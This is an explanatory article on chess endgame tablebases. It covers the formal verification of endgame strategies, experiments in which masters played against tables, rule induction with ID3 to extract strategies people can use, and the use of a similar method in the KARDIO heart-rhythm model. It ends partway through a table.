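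They first tested the strategy with backward analysis. The program works like the one that builds a table, except that it considers only the strategy's move for White in each position. It took half a day to write and exposed several bugs in their first version of the strategy. After they fixed these, the program showed in five seconds that White mates within 33 moves from all 175,168 positions, compared with at most 16 moves under perfect play.

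This test showed that the strategy works but not why. To explain why, they proved six statements. Black can never capture the rook. The mating moves give mate, and the preparing moves lead to it. White needs the strategy's last two kinds of move only during the first three turns. After that, as long as the room is larger than 3, three turns either shrink it or leave it the same size and bring the white king closer to the critical square. Once the room is 3 or smaller, White can start the mating moves after at most three more turns.

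The room and the distance serve the same purpose here as depth does in the consistency check. Neither can shrink forever, so White must eventually reach the mate. A person can also see both of them on the board, unlike the number in a table.

The researchers checked the six statements in an ordinary program, a constraint solver and the proof assistant Isabelle, but only Isabelle could combine them into a proof of the whole strategy. They also found that a condition in Bratko's handwritten proof was incomplete because it didn't exclude positions where the black king is in check.

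They then proved the strategy for square boards of every size from 4 × 4 upwards, which no finite table could cover. Backward analysis helped here too by finding positions on the 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 boards where the strategy gave no move. Adding an eighth kind of move fixed this. Isabelle used an outside program to solve the hardest parts. Accepting that program's answers took 136 seconds, while checking them step by step took about 37 minutes.

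Their definitions leave out the fifty-move rule and the rule about repeated positions. This doesn't matter on the ordinary board, because the strategy never repeats a position and always mates within 33 moves.

Recent projects use the proof assistant Lean in a similar way. *Chess in Lean 4*, an unfinished library, can prove individual forced wins, such as a famous mate in two by Paul Morphy. For *The transversal achievement game on a square grid* (2026), an AI system helped write the formal proof of a winning strategy, and Lean's kernel checked it. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) uses an ordinary program to propose answers for a trading card game and Lean to certify them. Because Lean checks the results in both papers, nobody has to trust the AI system or the program that produced them.

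People still have to trust whatever does the checking. In *The square achievement game on n × n boards* (2026), Lean's kernel checks the general theorems, but the large calculations run as compiled code, so an error in Lean's compiler could let a false result through. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* also relies on compiled code for some of its results.

### Whether the table answers the right question

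A formal proof shows that a table agrees with a set of definitions. Someone still has to check those definitions against the rulebook, which is much easier than reading millions of rows. Janičić and colleagues therefore advise keeping the basic definitions few and simple enough for a person to inspect.

Outside games, there may be no rulebook to check a table against. For example, people who build tables for avoiding aircraft collisions have to estimate how aircraft and pilots behave.

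Even in chess, a table that agrees with the rulebook isn't useful for every purpose, because it assumes a perfect opponent. A player who is losing to a human wants the move most likely to provoke a mistake. A correct table of depths to mate gives the move that delays mate the longest, but the correct reply to that move may be easy to find.

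## Testing whether people can follow a table's play

Chess players have tried to beat endgame tables, learn from them and explain their moves. Their success varied greatly from ending to ending and also depended on the time and help available to them.

### Queen against rook

At a 1977 computing conference in Toronto, Ken Thompson invited two International Masters to play the side with the queen against his table: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. According to Michie and Johnston, masters can ordinarily count on winning this ending against anyone. Berliner and Day tried many times and failed, although every position they faced was a theoretical win.

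The main rule players learn for defending this ending is to keep the king and rook together, so that the king can protect the rook. When they are apart, a queen can often give check and attack the rook with the same move, then take the rook after the king moves out of check. The program repeatedly separated them because the table showed that it would last longer that way. When the masters asked about its strategy, the only answer they got was that it was in the table.

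The grandmaster Walter Browne later played two games against Thompson's chess machine, Belle, which used the same table to defend. The games started from the two positions that take longest to win, where White needs 31 moves to capture the rook or give mate. Belle could claim a draw after 50 moves. *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* (Haworth, 2003) lists every move by Browne that left him needing more moves than the best choice would have.

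| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Moves needed with perfect play | 31 | 31 |
| Moves on which Browne lost ground | 14 | 12 |
| Total ground lost, in moves | 27 | 19 |
| Moves needed in all | 58 | 50 |
| Result | Draw after 50 moves | Win on move 50 |

Browne made progress too slowly, and in the first game he lost ground on six moves in a row, but he never made a move that turned the win into a theoretical draw. He prepared exhaustively for the second game, using the computer's analysis of the first, and then made progress at points where he had previously stalled.

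To estimate Browne's skill, Haworth compares him with an imaginary player who chooses each move with probability proportional to 1/d^c, where d is the number of moves still needed afterwards. If c is 0, this player moves at random, and as c grows, the play approaches perfection. Browne's play corresponded to a c of roughly 20 in both games. A player at that level is (21/20)^20, or about 2.65, times as likely to choose a move that leaves 20 moves to go as one that leaves 21.

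Belle apparently chose at random between equally long defences. In the second game it had four such choices before the decisive stretch, and it picked the one that would have been hardest for a player of Browne's level only once. Haworth calculates that the best choices would have delayed Browne by about another quarter of a move on average. Browne won on the last possible move, so a delay of one more move would have meant a draw.

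In *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, Jansen (1992) tested this kind of defence on people. One program used only the table, while another also used rules of thumb about how people play the ending. People made larger errors on average against the second program. The program in Toronto used no such rules, so the masters failed against a defence that was not designed to confuse them.

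### Two bishops against a knight

John Roycroft, a leading endgame specialist and editor of the quarterly endgame magazine EG, set himself a harder test. He was a strong player but not a master. EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* describes how Thompson became interested in using his machine for endgame research in 1981 and wrote to Roycroft two years later to ask which five-piece ending to examine. Roycroft was certain it should be two bishops against a knight.

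Players had long considered two bishops against a knight a draw. In 1851 Kling and Horwitz published a defensive formation in which the knight stands diagonally next to a corner square, with its king nearby. Thompson's table showed in 1983 that the bishops win from almost every position, although it can take them 66 moves to capture the knight. The defender can reach the old formation but can't stay in it.

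*Expert Against Oracle* (1988) is Roycroft's account of his experiment, one of a series of studies that Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) describe in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*. He chose the ending, which has about 250 million positions, because he thought it too complex for an unaided specialist to master thoroughly. Starting in October 1984, he studied it for months. He could use any help he liked, but from the table itself he could use only 12 lines of play that had already been taken from it. Then he played ten test positions against the table, winning eight and abandoning two.

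The ratio of moves needed to moves played was 38 percent, so he took about 2.6 times as many moves as necessary. At that rate, a player can finish within 50 moves only if perfect play would win in 19 or fewer. Browne's ratio in his second game was 62 percent, but that game had fewer pieces on the board and he had already played a practice game against the table.

Roycroft did much better with rook against knight, another ending that nobody fully understood before it had a table. He claimed to have mastered its winning positions, and when Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett used a table to test him in 1980, every move he played was perfect. The longest win in that ending takes 27 moves, according to Ströhlein's figures. Roycroft could play it perfectly and still struggle with an ending whose wins can take more than twice as long.

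In the second part of the experiment, Roycroft had unlimited access to the two-bishops table, where he could look up all the best moves in any position and how many moves remained. Michie and Hayes-Michie conclude that he achieved "at least partial mastery" but could not master the whole ending. He also began publishing detailed descriptions in EG of how to win the ending. He credited these descriptions to long sessions with the table.

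Even before the experiment, Roycroft had divided one of the longest wins into five phases:

| Phase | What happens | Approximate length in moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White frees a trapped king or bishop | 12 |
| 2 | White drives Black from the centre, and Black sets up the old formation | 14 |
| 3 | White forces the black king out of the formation for good | 8 |
| 4 | The black king tries to rebuild the formation but ends up at the edge | Over 20 |
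| 5 | White wins the knight | 12 |

Some of these phases are more useful to a player than others. For phase 3, Roycroft knew of only four positions in which White can drive the king out without letting it rebuild the formation in another corner, so White can aim for one of them. Phase 4 appeared in no textbook, and he wrote of its "excruciating slowness and mystery". He describes how it begins and ends but gives no rule for choosing the moves in between, which a player would need.

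### Where people go wrong

Roycroft and Browne were exceptional players who prepared for their tests. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied mistakes in ordinary games in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, using tables for positions with up to six pieces. They checked 24.6 million moves from an online chess server and 880,000 from international tournaments. They counted a move as a blunder only if it worsened the game value, for example by turning a win into a draw, so Browne's slow moves would not have counted.

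Their main measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential, β. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The chance of a blunder is then β/(c − (c − 1)β). The formula fits the data well if c is about 15 for the online players and 100 for the tournament players. It gives the following chances:

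| Share of moves that are blunders | Online players | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 2.8 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 50 percent | 6.3 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 90 percent | 37.5 percent | 8.3 percent |

The researchers then had a program predict whether a player would blunder. They used a sample in which half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The program was 75 percent accurate when it used measures of the position's difficulty, 55 percent when it used the players' ratings, and 53 percent when it used the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty did not improve the prediction.

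Skill still matters. When the researchers compared players in the same position, ratings alone predicted blunders with 62 percent accuracy. Ratings were a weak guide across all positions because the positions differed so much in danger. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90 percent of the moves were wrong than players rated 1200 did when 30 percent were.

In a few common positions, stronger players blundered away a forced win more often than weaker ones. They may have relied on a rule of thumb that usually works but fails in these positions, just as the rule about keeping king and rook together failed as a guide to the table's defence in Toronto. The study did not investigate this explanation.

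People were also worse than the program at predicting mistakes. In an online quiz, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions and had to pick the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69 percent of the time, and the program 79 percent. Nearly all the program's accuracy came from the blunder potential, a single number calculated from a table. A teacher could use that number to find positions that students are likely to get wrong, but would still have to work out why they are difficult.

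Most of the online games gave each player three minutes in total, so haste may have caused many of the mistakes. Accuracy on the tournament data was similar, at 77 percent, and again came entirely from the difficulty of the position.

### Three reasons a table can be inscrutable

When Michie and Johnston call the result of the method inscrutable, they treat three separate problems as one. The table's entries come without reasons, the process of building the table doesn't explain any particular answer, and the game itself may have no explanation short enough for people to use.

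A player can partly make up for the table's lack of reasons by looking up neighbouring positions. In the earlier example, where the program moves its queen to c7 instead of taking a rook, looking up both moves shows that the queen move mates one move sooner. With so few moves left, the player can follow every line to the end. If the win takes 30 moves, each lookup only gives the player another unexplained number.

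| Question | How to get an answer from the table |
|---|---|
| Is this position won, and how soon? | Look up the position |
| What if I play this instead? | Look up the position after the move |
| What is my opponent threatening? | Look up the opponent's moves as if it were the opponent's turn |
| Would it be better not to have to move? | Compare the entries for each side to move |
| How often does this rule of thumb work? | Apply the rule to every position and count |
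| What is the plan? | None |
| What should I remember for next time? | None |

Jansen used the table for queen against rook to measure how often rules of thumb such as "give check" help at different distances from the win. This method can test only rules that someone has already thought of, but programs can also derive rules from a table automatically.

Knowing how a table was built doesn't give the reasons for its answers. Michie and Johnston imagine a chemist who uses a table to identify substances from their mass spectra, the patterns made by the weights of a molecule's fragments. If the chemist asks why a pattern indicates a particular compound, even an exact account of how the entry got into the table would not help much. In chess, a person can understand every step of retrograde analysis and still not know why the rook should move away from its king, because the same steps produced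 all the other entries too.

Whether a game has a short explanation is harder to establish. Every endgame table has one in a sense, since the rules of chess and the backward procedure fit into a small program, but a person at the board can't carry out that procedure. There may be no method that is both short enough to remember and quick enough to use.

Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted to study an ending that had no such method. They called a subject "ultra-complex" if experts have no effective concepts for it and can't construct any. Two bishops against a knight seemed to qualify until Roycroft partly mastered it, so they moved on to queen against two bishops, where the longest win takes 71 moves. In the late 1980s Roycroft sent one of these wins to 13 masters and endgame specialists and asked them to describe the main features of the play. He enclosed his five phases for two bishops against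 a knight as a model.

Only three replied, and they did not want their names published. One saw no phases, just recurring features such as the queen's sudden moves to distant squares. Another put breaks between phases after moves 5, 24 and 60. The third put them after moves 10 and 43, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen.

The master who found four phases doubted that they were real, and suspected that there was no organised pattern for when to use each manoeuvre. The master still thought players could learn to win the ending if they accepted taking longer than the computer. Three replies about a single line of play can't show whether a pattern exists, and the master wanted to see more examples.

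The reply also pointed out a limit on querying a table. Queen against two bishops has a known drawing formation, which Italian writers analysed in the 1760s. The master believed there was at least one more position of a similar type and could check it against the table, but did not expect the computer to find others. This was too pessimistic, because a program can list every drawn position in a complete table. But the list would include many positions where Black happens to have a tactical trick, and somebody would have to define a lasting formation before the program could filter those positions out.

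### The human window

Michie explains these difficulties by placing programs on a scale according to how much they store and how much they calculate. At one end, a lookup program can only show the table entry when a user asks for a reason. At the other, a look-ahead program can print its whole search, but that may contain a million or a hundred million positions, far more than anyone can read. What Michie calls the human window is the range between these extremes in which a program needs about as much memory and calculation as a person has. He and Johnston argue that programs should work within it even if they perform less well, especially where lives depend on them, as in air traffic control and air defence.

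Michie and Johnston estimate that a person takes in about 30 bits a second, makes about 18 simple distinctions a second during mental work, and can keep about seven items in mind at once. At 18 positions a second, going through a million would take more than 15 hours, and going through a hundred million would take about 64 days. A full printout of a search is therefore too long for a person to follow.

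Limits on how much information people can take in and store don't fully explain why tables are hard to follow. With one byte for each of its 3,494,568 positions, a table for queen against rook holds about 28 million bits. A person taking in 30 bits a second without a break could read it in 11 days, and Michie and Johnston estimate that people can store about 10 billion bits by the age of 50. At the same rate, a table for two bishops against a knight would take about two years. The difficulty must therefore lie partly in the form of the information. Michie and Johnston note that professional memory performers have no better memory than anyone else, and remember long lists by turning them into stories and associations. It is hard to do this with a column of depths.

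A person doesn't have to memorise the table to win queen against rook, however. Friedel recounts that he had the world champions Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov try to win the ending against his home computer after a round at a tournament in Brussels. They tried hurriedly and failed. Peter Leko, a 14-year-old staying at Friedel's house, also failed at first. By breakfast the next day, he had found a winning strategy by thinking about it in bed in the dark, and he then played flawlessly against the computer. This is only an anecdote about an exceptional player, but it suggests that the ending has a method that fits within the human window, and that the masters in Toronto failed because they hadn't found it yet.

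People who learned from tables did so by working with small parts of them. Browne studied a game he had just failed to win, and Roycroft asked about positions that interested him. *Expert Against Oracle* was published in the same year as the experiment with the 71-move win. By then, other players could read about two bishops against a knight without using the table.

One of them was the Dutch grandmaster Jan Timman. *A Database as a Second* (a second is an assistant who helps a chess player prepare) describes a game he played at Linares in 1992 against Jonathan Speelman, another of the 13 masters whom Roycroft had asked about queen against two bishops. The players adjourned in a position that could lead to two bishops against a knight. Timman prepared for the resumption with published computer analysis of that ending, and won. His preparation was unusual for its time, since apart from this,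 endgame tables had had little effect on how grandmasters played.

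## Extracting a strategy people can use, and what it costs

Browne and Roycroft learned from tables by studying a few games or positions at a time. A program can instead derive general rules from all the entries, a method called rule induction. People can use the rules only if the concepts in them are familiar, and a list of positions and results contains no concepts. So in the most successful projects, chess players chose the concepts and a program worked out how to combine them.

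### The procedure

1. Choose features that a player would recognise, such as "White's king is ahead of the pawn", and write a short program to test for each.
2. Work out the features of every position, and attach the result from the table.
3. Look for clashes, which are positions with the same features but different results. No rule can separate them, so add a feature or redefine one.
4. Induce a rule from a small sample of the examples.
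5. Test the rule on the whole table. If it gets some positions wrong, add a few of them to the sample and go back to step 4.
6. Show the rule to a player. If it is hard to follow, split the problem into smaller questions and induce a rule for each.

Shapiro's *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983) reports that king and pawn against king has 83,622 legal positions with Black to move. His features occurred in only 2,412 combinations, and 304 examples were enough to induce a rule that was correct for every position. Induction normally involves guessing about unseen cases, but there are none here because step 5 covers every position.

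Exceptions to the rules take the most work. In *Representation of Knowledge for Chess Endgames*, Bramer (1977) argues that a programmer should treat a position that doesn't fit the rules as part of a wider class rather than as a special case, because the same position rarely comes up again. He revised his own rules for king and pawn against king six times. The main problems came from pawns at the edge of the board and pawns that had not yet moved. The final version sorts positions into 19 classes.

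### How ID3 picks its next question

Shapiro used ID3, a program Ross Quinlan developed in the late 1970s from earlier work by Earl Hunt. ID3 produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. At each point it picks the question that leaves the least uncertainty about the result.

Uncertainty here is the same measure that gave the minimum size of a compressed table. If a share p of the examples has one result and the rest have the other, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. It is 1 bit when the examples split evenly between the two results and 0 when they all have the same result.

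Shapiro's toy example is whether to use an umbrella. The weather is wet, dry or blustery, and you may be sheltered or not, and already soaked or not, which makes 12 situations. An umbrella is worth using in only one of them, when the weather is wet and you are neither sheltered nor soaked, so the uncertainty about whether to use it is 0.414 bits.

If ID3 tests the weather first, the eight dry and blustery situations are settled. One of the four wet situations calls for an umbrella, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.811 bits among them. Wet situations make up a third of the total, so the average uncertainty left is 0.270 bits. Testing for shelter first settles only six situations and leaves 0.325 bits, as does testing whether you are soaked. ID3 therefore starts with the weather. In the wet branch the other two tests are equally good, so ID3 uses the one that comes first in the programmer's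 list.

The same calculation works for real chess positions. White wins 48,795 of the 83,622 positions with king and pawn against king and Black to move, so the uncertainty about whether White wins is 0.980 bits. A good first question is whether the pawn can run, meaning that it can safely reach the last row without any move by its own king. It can in 36,958 positions, and White wins them all. White also wins 11,837 of the other 46,664, so the answer reduces the average uncertainty to 0.456 bits. Asking instead whether the pawn is on the edge of the board would reduce it by less than 0.0001 bits, because White wins about 59 percent of those positions and 58 percent of the rest.

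The edge still matters, because pawns there need different rules. ID3 scores each question by its immediate effect, so it can undervalue one that is useful only in combination with others. A player who knows the ending can make up for this by dividing the problem in advance.

### King and pawn against king

Tim Niblett, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, divided the ending into five questions, and Shapiro used ID3 to induce a tree for each. A sixth tree combines the answers. In the following table, a node is a question or a result in a tree.

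| Tree | Features available | Nodes | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the pawn run? | 8 | 17 | 16 |
| Can White win with a pawn on the edge? | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Can White's king reach a key square ahead of the pawn? | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| Can White win with a pawn on row 5 or 6? | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| Can White's king get next to a pawn on row 7? | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Does White win? | 6 | 13 | 9 |

White wins if the answer to any of the first five questions is yes. If all five answers are no, White can still win by making two threats that Black cannot stop with a single move. In one of Shapiro's examples, Black can stop the pawn from running by moving the king to the g-file, or stop White's king from reaching a key square by moving to h6, but no move does both. The existing trees could not detect this, so Shapiro had to add a feature for it.

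The six trees give the right result in all 83,622 positions. Inducing them took 2.6 seconds of computing time, and calculating the features took about another 100 minutes. The human work took about six weeks, at least half of it spent on special cases in two of the trees. The tree for edge pawns took eight rounds to remove every clash, and its number of features grew from four to ten.

Niblett chose the questions and looked for the cause of each clash, and he and Shapiro designed the features. The program found the clashes and put the questions in order, so Michie and Johnston give it too much credit when they present these trees as original knowledge created by a machine. Even so, chess books had only vague and incomplete rules for the ending, although masters find it almost trivial to play.

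Shapiro also gave ID3 all the features at once, without Niblett's five questions. By varying the starting sample, he obtained 128 trees that were also correct for every position. They were harder to understand, and each took about 140 seconds to induce.

| Method | Average time to classify a position |
|---|---|
| Lookup in the table | 4.5 milliseconds |
| Trees for Niblett's five questions | 19.1 milliseconds |
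| Single trees, average of 128 | 23.9 milliseconds |
| Fastest single tree | 13.9 milliseconds |

Making the rules readable therefore cost no accuracy, and the readable trees were faster than most of the others.

A strategy with few rules can still be hard for people to follow. Shapiro cites a review by Danny Kopec of earlier programs for the same ending. One, by Don Beal, was a decision table of 48 rules that was fast, compact and always right, but impossible for readers to understand. Bramer's program had about 20 rules, which he worked out from his own knowledge of chess, and it found the best move in every position with White to move.

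### Pawn against rook

King and pawn against king and rook is much harder. Shapiro considered only positions where White is to move and the pawn is on a7, one step from promotion. White wins 129,825 of these 209,718 positions. The chess masters he consulted thought nobody could ever write down complete rules for them.

White wins unless something delays the promotion long enough for Black to exploit it. Black may be able to check White's king, threaten mate, or attack the king and the new queen at once. White's own king may be on the promotion square. Shapiro and his colleagues turned these delays into 35 features and nine trees with 108 nodes in total. Shapiro limited each tree to seven features and tried to keep the program for each feature short enough to fit on one screen.

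At first they had no table for this ending, so people supplied the examples. Two students at the University of Illinois helped design the first version of the rules. Kopec then tried to make it fail with 263 positions of his own, which exposed 23 bugs. When a table became available, a check against it found the rules wrong about only 15 of the 209,718 positions, or 0.007 percent. Correcting these errors took two hours.

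A similar project shows the risk of working without a table. A student named Reinke used the same tools for positions with the pawn on b7. After he finished, a check against a table showed that his rules were right in 94.8 percent of the 206,424 positions, which left more than 10,000 wrong.

The rules also exposed an error in the table. In one position, White can promote the pawn by capturing Black's rook, but promoting to a queen gives stalemate. The builder had assumed that promoting to a rook would avoid the draw, but that gives stalemate too, and a bishop or knight is not enough to win. The rules and the table were unlikely to contain the same mistakes because they came from such different methods.

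The program can also use the trees to explain its answers. Suppose White has a king on g8 and a pawn on a7, Black has a king on c7 and a rook on d4, and White is to move. The program reports that White doesn't win because Black has a double attack, and that the black king guards the square the rook attacks from. A player can check this on the board. If the pawn becomes a queen on a8, the rook moves to d8 and attacks both the king and the new queen. White can take the rook with the queen, but the black king then takes the queen, and the game is a draw.

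Shapiro had the program produce three forms of explanation, and Kopec preferred the shortest, which leaves out every test that didn't affect the answer. Kopec was a master who had helped to correct the rules, so his preference doesn't show that a beginner could follow the explanations.

### From results to moves

Like a table without depths, Shapiro's trees show which moves keep the win but not which ones make progress.

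Ivan Bratko's rules for king and rook against king do tell White what to play. White takes the first item on this list that is possible, without allowing stalemate or losing the rook:

1. Give mate within two moves.
2. Use the rook to shrink the area open to the black king.
3. Bring the white king closer to the black king.
4. Make a waiting move that keeps the gains so far.
5. Place the rook so that it separates the two kings.

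These rules and the condition about stalemate and the rook's safety make up the six rules that Michie and Johnston print. For example, suppose the white king is far away, the rook is on a5 and the black king is on e7. The black king has rows 6 to 8, or 24 squares. Moving the rook to a6 reduces this to 16. If the black king later moves to attack the rook, White can move the rook to h6, which keeps the king on the last two rows.

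Bratko wrote these rules himself. He put them into a program that helped him cross-check, revise and prove them. When he translated the result back into English, it was shorter and clearer than anything in the chess books. Michie and Johnston say a child could learn the rules and play the ending as skilfully as a master. That is plausible, but finding a mate in two still takes some calculation.

The same approach failed with rook against knight. Bratko wrote rules for defending with the knight, and Niblett built a table to check them (*Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, 1982). The table revealed errors in both the original rules and Bratko's second version. Niblett concluded that trying to write correct rules in this form led to a system that was hard to change and understand. He was also surprised to find that correct play in this ending is difficult even for masters.

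Roycroft had played the winning side of that ending perfectly in Kopec and Niblett's test, so a person can have a skill that nobody has managed to write down. Shapiro thinks this is normal, because experts are good at making decisions but have largely forgotten how they learned to make them. They are much better at supplying examples, so he built a version of ID3 that lets an expert add examples one at a time and watch the rule change.

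Guid, Možina and colleagues took this further in *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2010), which deals with king, bishop and knight against king. Their program picks out positions that its current rules handle badly, and an expert explains what matters in each one. The program must then use those reasons in its new rules. The expert never has to describe the whole strategy at once. The aim is to produce teaching material for this ending, which is notoriously hard to win.

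### Exact rules without concepts

A program can also compress a table into rules without help from a chess player. Gomboc and Shelton do this in *Lossless compression via two-level logic minimization*, with a method engineers developed to simplify electronic circuits. They write each position as a row of binary digits, with one digit for whose turn it is and six for the square of each piece. If two rows differ in only one digit and have the same result, the program merges them and marks that digit as irrelevant. It then keeps enlarging the merged rows, called clauses, and removing any that others already cover.

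| Ending | Clauses needed |
|---|---|
| King and bishop against king | 1 |
| King and rook against king | 158 |
| King and pawn against king | 2,004 |
| King and rook against king and pawn | 40,943 |

The clauses give the exact result of every position. With a bishop, one clause is enough because every position is drawn. Gomboc and Shelton also ran a shortened version, which took 142 hours instead of 605 for king and rook against king and pawn but left more clauses. The method is competitive for storage, since the shortened version's clauses for nearly all endings with up to four pieces took up 948,292 bytes, compared with 1,017,456 for the results in Syzygy format.

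However, nobody could learn chess from the clauses. The counts for king and rook against king lead to a far simpler rule. White wins all 175,168 positions with White to move, so a position with Black to move is drawn only if Black can take the rook immediately or is in stalemate. These two conditions replace all 158 clauses, but only for someone who already knows what capture and stalemate mean.

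Features add complexity too, because each contains a small program. The programs for Shapiro's features in the ending with pawn against rook averaged about 15 statements, so 35 features come to more than 500 statements. A count of 108 nodes doesn't include them. A chess player doesn't notice this complexity, since recognising a double attack takes no conscious effort.

A well-chosen feature can help explain the answers in a table. Van Rijn and Vis (2016), in *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi*, studied a Chinese game in which animals of different strengths try to reach the opponent's den. They built tables for endings with up to four pieces and learned decision trees for those with two. When the two animals are equally strong and cannot leap over water, no position is drawn, and the winner depends largely on whether the distance between them is odd or even.

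Either animal can capture the other when they are next to each other, at a distance of 1. Each move takes an animal one square along a row or column, so it changes the distance by exactly 1. If the distance is odd on White's turn, it will be even on every one of Black's turns, so Black can never capture. Only White can then safely block the other's path.

With about nine kinds of feature, van Rijn and Vis found error-free trees for every two-piece ending. They sometimes preferred a simpler tree with a few mistakes, such as one for a tiger or lion against an elephant that misclassifies 16 positions.

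### Readable rules that play badly

Familiar concepts don't guarantee good moves. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) tested seven patterns from PAL, an older learning program. Most beginners learn these patterns, such as the fork, which attacks two pieces at once, and the pin, which stops a piece from moving because it shields its king.

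They turned each pattern into a rule that suggests up to three moves, and applied the rules to 325,830 positions from 5,000 online games. They then measured how much worse the suggested moves were than the best ones, according to a chess program that looked only one move ahead.

| Rule | Share of positions where it applies | Error according to Stockfish | Error according to Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
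| Threaten a piece | 96 percent | 379 | 9.2 |
| Give check | 45 percent | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork | 32 percent | 676 | 4.7 |
| Pin | 79 percent | 526 | 4.9 |
| Random legal move | 100 percent | 328 | 8.3 |

Five of the seven rules did better than random moves when evaluated with Maia, which imitates human players, in this case beginners. All seven did worse than random moves when evaluated with Stockfish. The rules describe what a move does but not whether it works, so they suggest a fork even if the opponent can take the forking piece. Shapiro's features avoid this because they include conditions, such as whether a king guards the square where the double attack happens. He could also check every rule against a complete table, which doesn't exist for whole games.

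### Four ways to measure the cost

A set of rules can fall short of a table in several ways, and a single score would hide the differences. In the comparison for king and rook against king, the 33 moves come from the strategy that Janičić and colleagues tested, which closely follows Bratko's.

| | Table | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right result | White wins every position with White to move | The same |
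| Longest win | 16 moves | 33 moves |
| Size | 175,168 depths with White to move | Six rules |
| Can a person carry it out? | Only by looking up every move | Yes, with some calculation |

The rules' only drawback in this ending is slower play. This hardly matters to a person, since Niblett notes that human play in simple endings is almost never the fastest possible.

In longer endings, slow play can turn a win into a draw. If rules for queen against rook lengthened the longest win in the same proportion, it would take about 64 moves instead of 31, and the defender could claim a draw after 50. Rules for such an ending have to win reasonably quickly as well as be correct.

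The size of a table or a set of rules is a poor guide to whether people can use it. In Syzygy format, the results for king and rook against king take up only 208 bytes, less than Bratko's rules take in English. A chess program can read that file, but it contains no plan for a person to follow.

A rule can also be made simpler by accepting a few errors. Two features in Shapiro's tree for whether the pawn can run deal only with special cases. Removing them shrinks the tree from 17 nodes to 13, and it is still right in 99.998 percent of positions, with about two errors in the whole ending. Shapiro suggests that people might prefer the shorter rule and deal with the exceptions in some other way. A complete table makes this safe because it shows exactly which positions are exceptions.

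### Whether people have to give anything up

In two endings, king and pawn against king and the one with the pawn on a7, the finished rules give the same results as the tables. Making a program understandable to people therefore does not always make it perform worse. But these are small endings, and the work took weeks even when the people involved knew which concepts to use.

Nobody in these studies produced a usable set of rules for queen against two bishops. Only three of the 13 masters asked to describe one of the ending's longest wins replied, which left few expert concepts to turn into features for ID3. Michie and Hayes-Michie therefore wanted programs to invent the intermediate concepts as well. They report substantial progress with two programs by Stephen Muggleton, DUCE and CIGOL, which group simple features into new concepts. This work is still some way from producing a strategy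 that a player could learn for an ending with about a hundred million positions.

An ending may have no strategy that people can use. Suppose it has a million positions, each either won or drawn. There are 2^1,000,000 ways to fill in the table, but at most 2^10,000 sets of rules that take 10,000 bits to write down. Almost none of the possible tables can therefore be described by rules that short.

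Chess tables follow from the short rules of the game, but those rules don't guarantee a strategy that a person could remember and apply. Failing to find such a strategy doesn't prove that none exists. An exact set of 48 rules for king and pawn against king already existed before Niblett and Shapiro's work, and it was hard to understand because of the way it was written, not because of the ending itself.

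People may also be able to learn new concepts from a program without first having them explained in words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched the internal values of its neural network for patterns that affected its choice of moves. They kept only patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples.

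Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again with new positions. All four did better the second time. Because there were only four players and they all followed the same sequence, the experiment can't separate the effect of learning the concepts from the effect of practice with this kind of puzzle. The correct answers were also AlphaZero's moves, which nobody can check against a table of the whole game. Repeating the experiment with an endgame table would fix the lack of a check, because the table would show whether each grandmaster's move kept the win and by how many moves it delayed the win.

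## Two uses outside games: diagnosing heart rhythms and training networks

Players had to supply concepts for the chess tables after someone had built them. A medical table from the early 1980s had familiar concepts from the start, because its builders computed it from a model of the heart. Programmers have since used the same method, working from answers back to problems, to make training examples for neural networks. The answers in these examples are usually easy to check, but the problems can differ from the ones people want to solve.

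### From faults to heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a curve. A small bump called the P wave marks the activation of the upper chambers, and a tall spike called the QRS complex marks the activation of the lower chambers. Faults in the heart's rhythm, or arrhythmias, change the shape, rate and spacing of these features. Doctors know which trace each simple arrhythmia produces, but a patient can have several at once, and no simple rule gives the combined trace. Medical books did not list the combinations systematically.

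Predicting the trace from the faults is much easier than inferring the faults from the trace. *An Experiment in Automatic Synthesis of Expert Knowledge through Qualitative Modelling* (Mozetič, Bratko and Lavrač, 1983) describes a program that predicts the traces for every possible combination of faults, then looks up traces in the results. The program became known as KARDIO, and Michie and Johnston present it as a use of the inverse-function method.

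The model treats the heart as a network in which four generators produce electrical impulses and two paths carry them. In each simple arrhythmia, one part is in an abnormal state. For example, a generator may produce no impulses, or a path may block them. The model's 62 if-then rules determine which impulses arise, how they travel and combine, and what they look like on the trace. The rules use descriptions such as "regular" or "between 100 and 250 beats a minute" instead of voltages, because doctors can't measure the values that an exact simulation of one patient would need.

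One rule covers impulses that start at the junction between the upper and lower chambers and spread to both. The P wave may then come shortly before the QRS complex, disappear inside it or follow it, so the same fault can produce three different traces.

The program went through the combinations of 26 simple arrhythmias, three of which cannot combine with any others, and discarded those that break the model's constraints. One constraint is that two generators can each keep up a permanent rhythm only if a complete block separates them. This also removes some combinations that can occur in a patient but don't show on an ordinary trace.

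| Arrhythmias at once | Combinations | Combinations the model allows |
|---|---|---|
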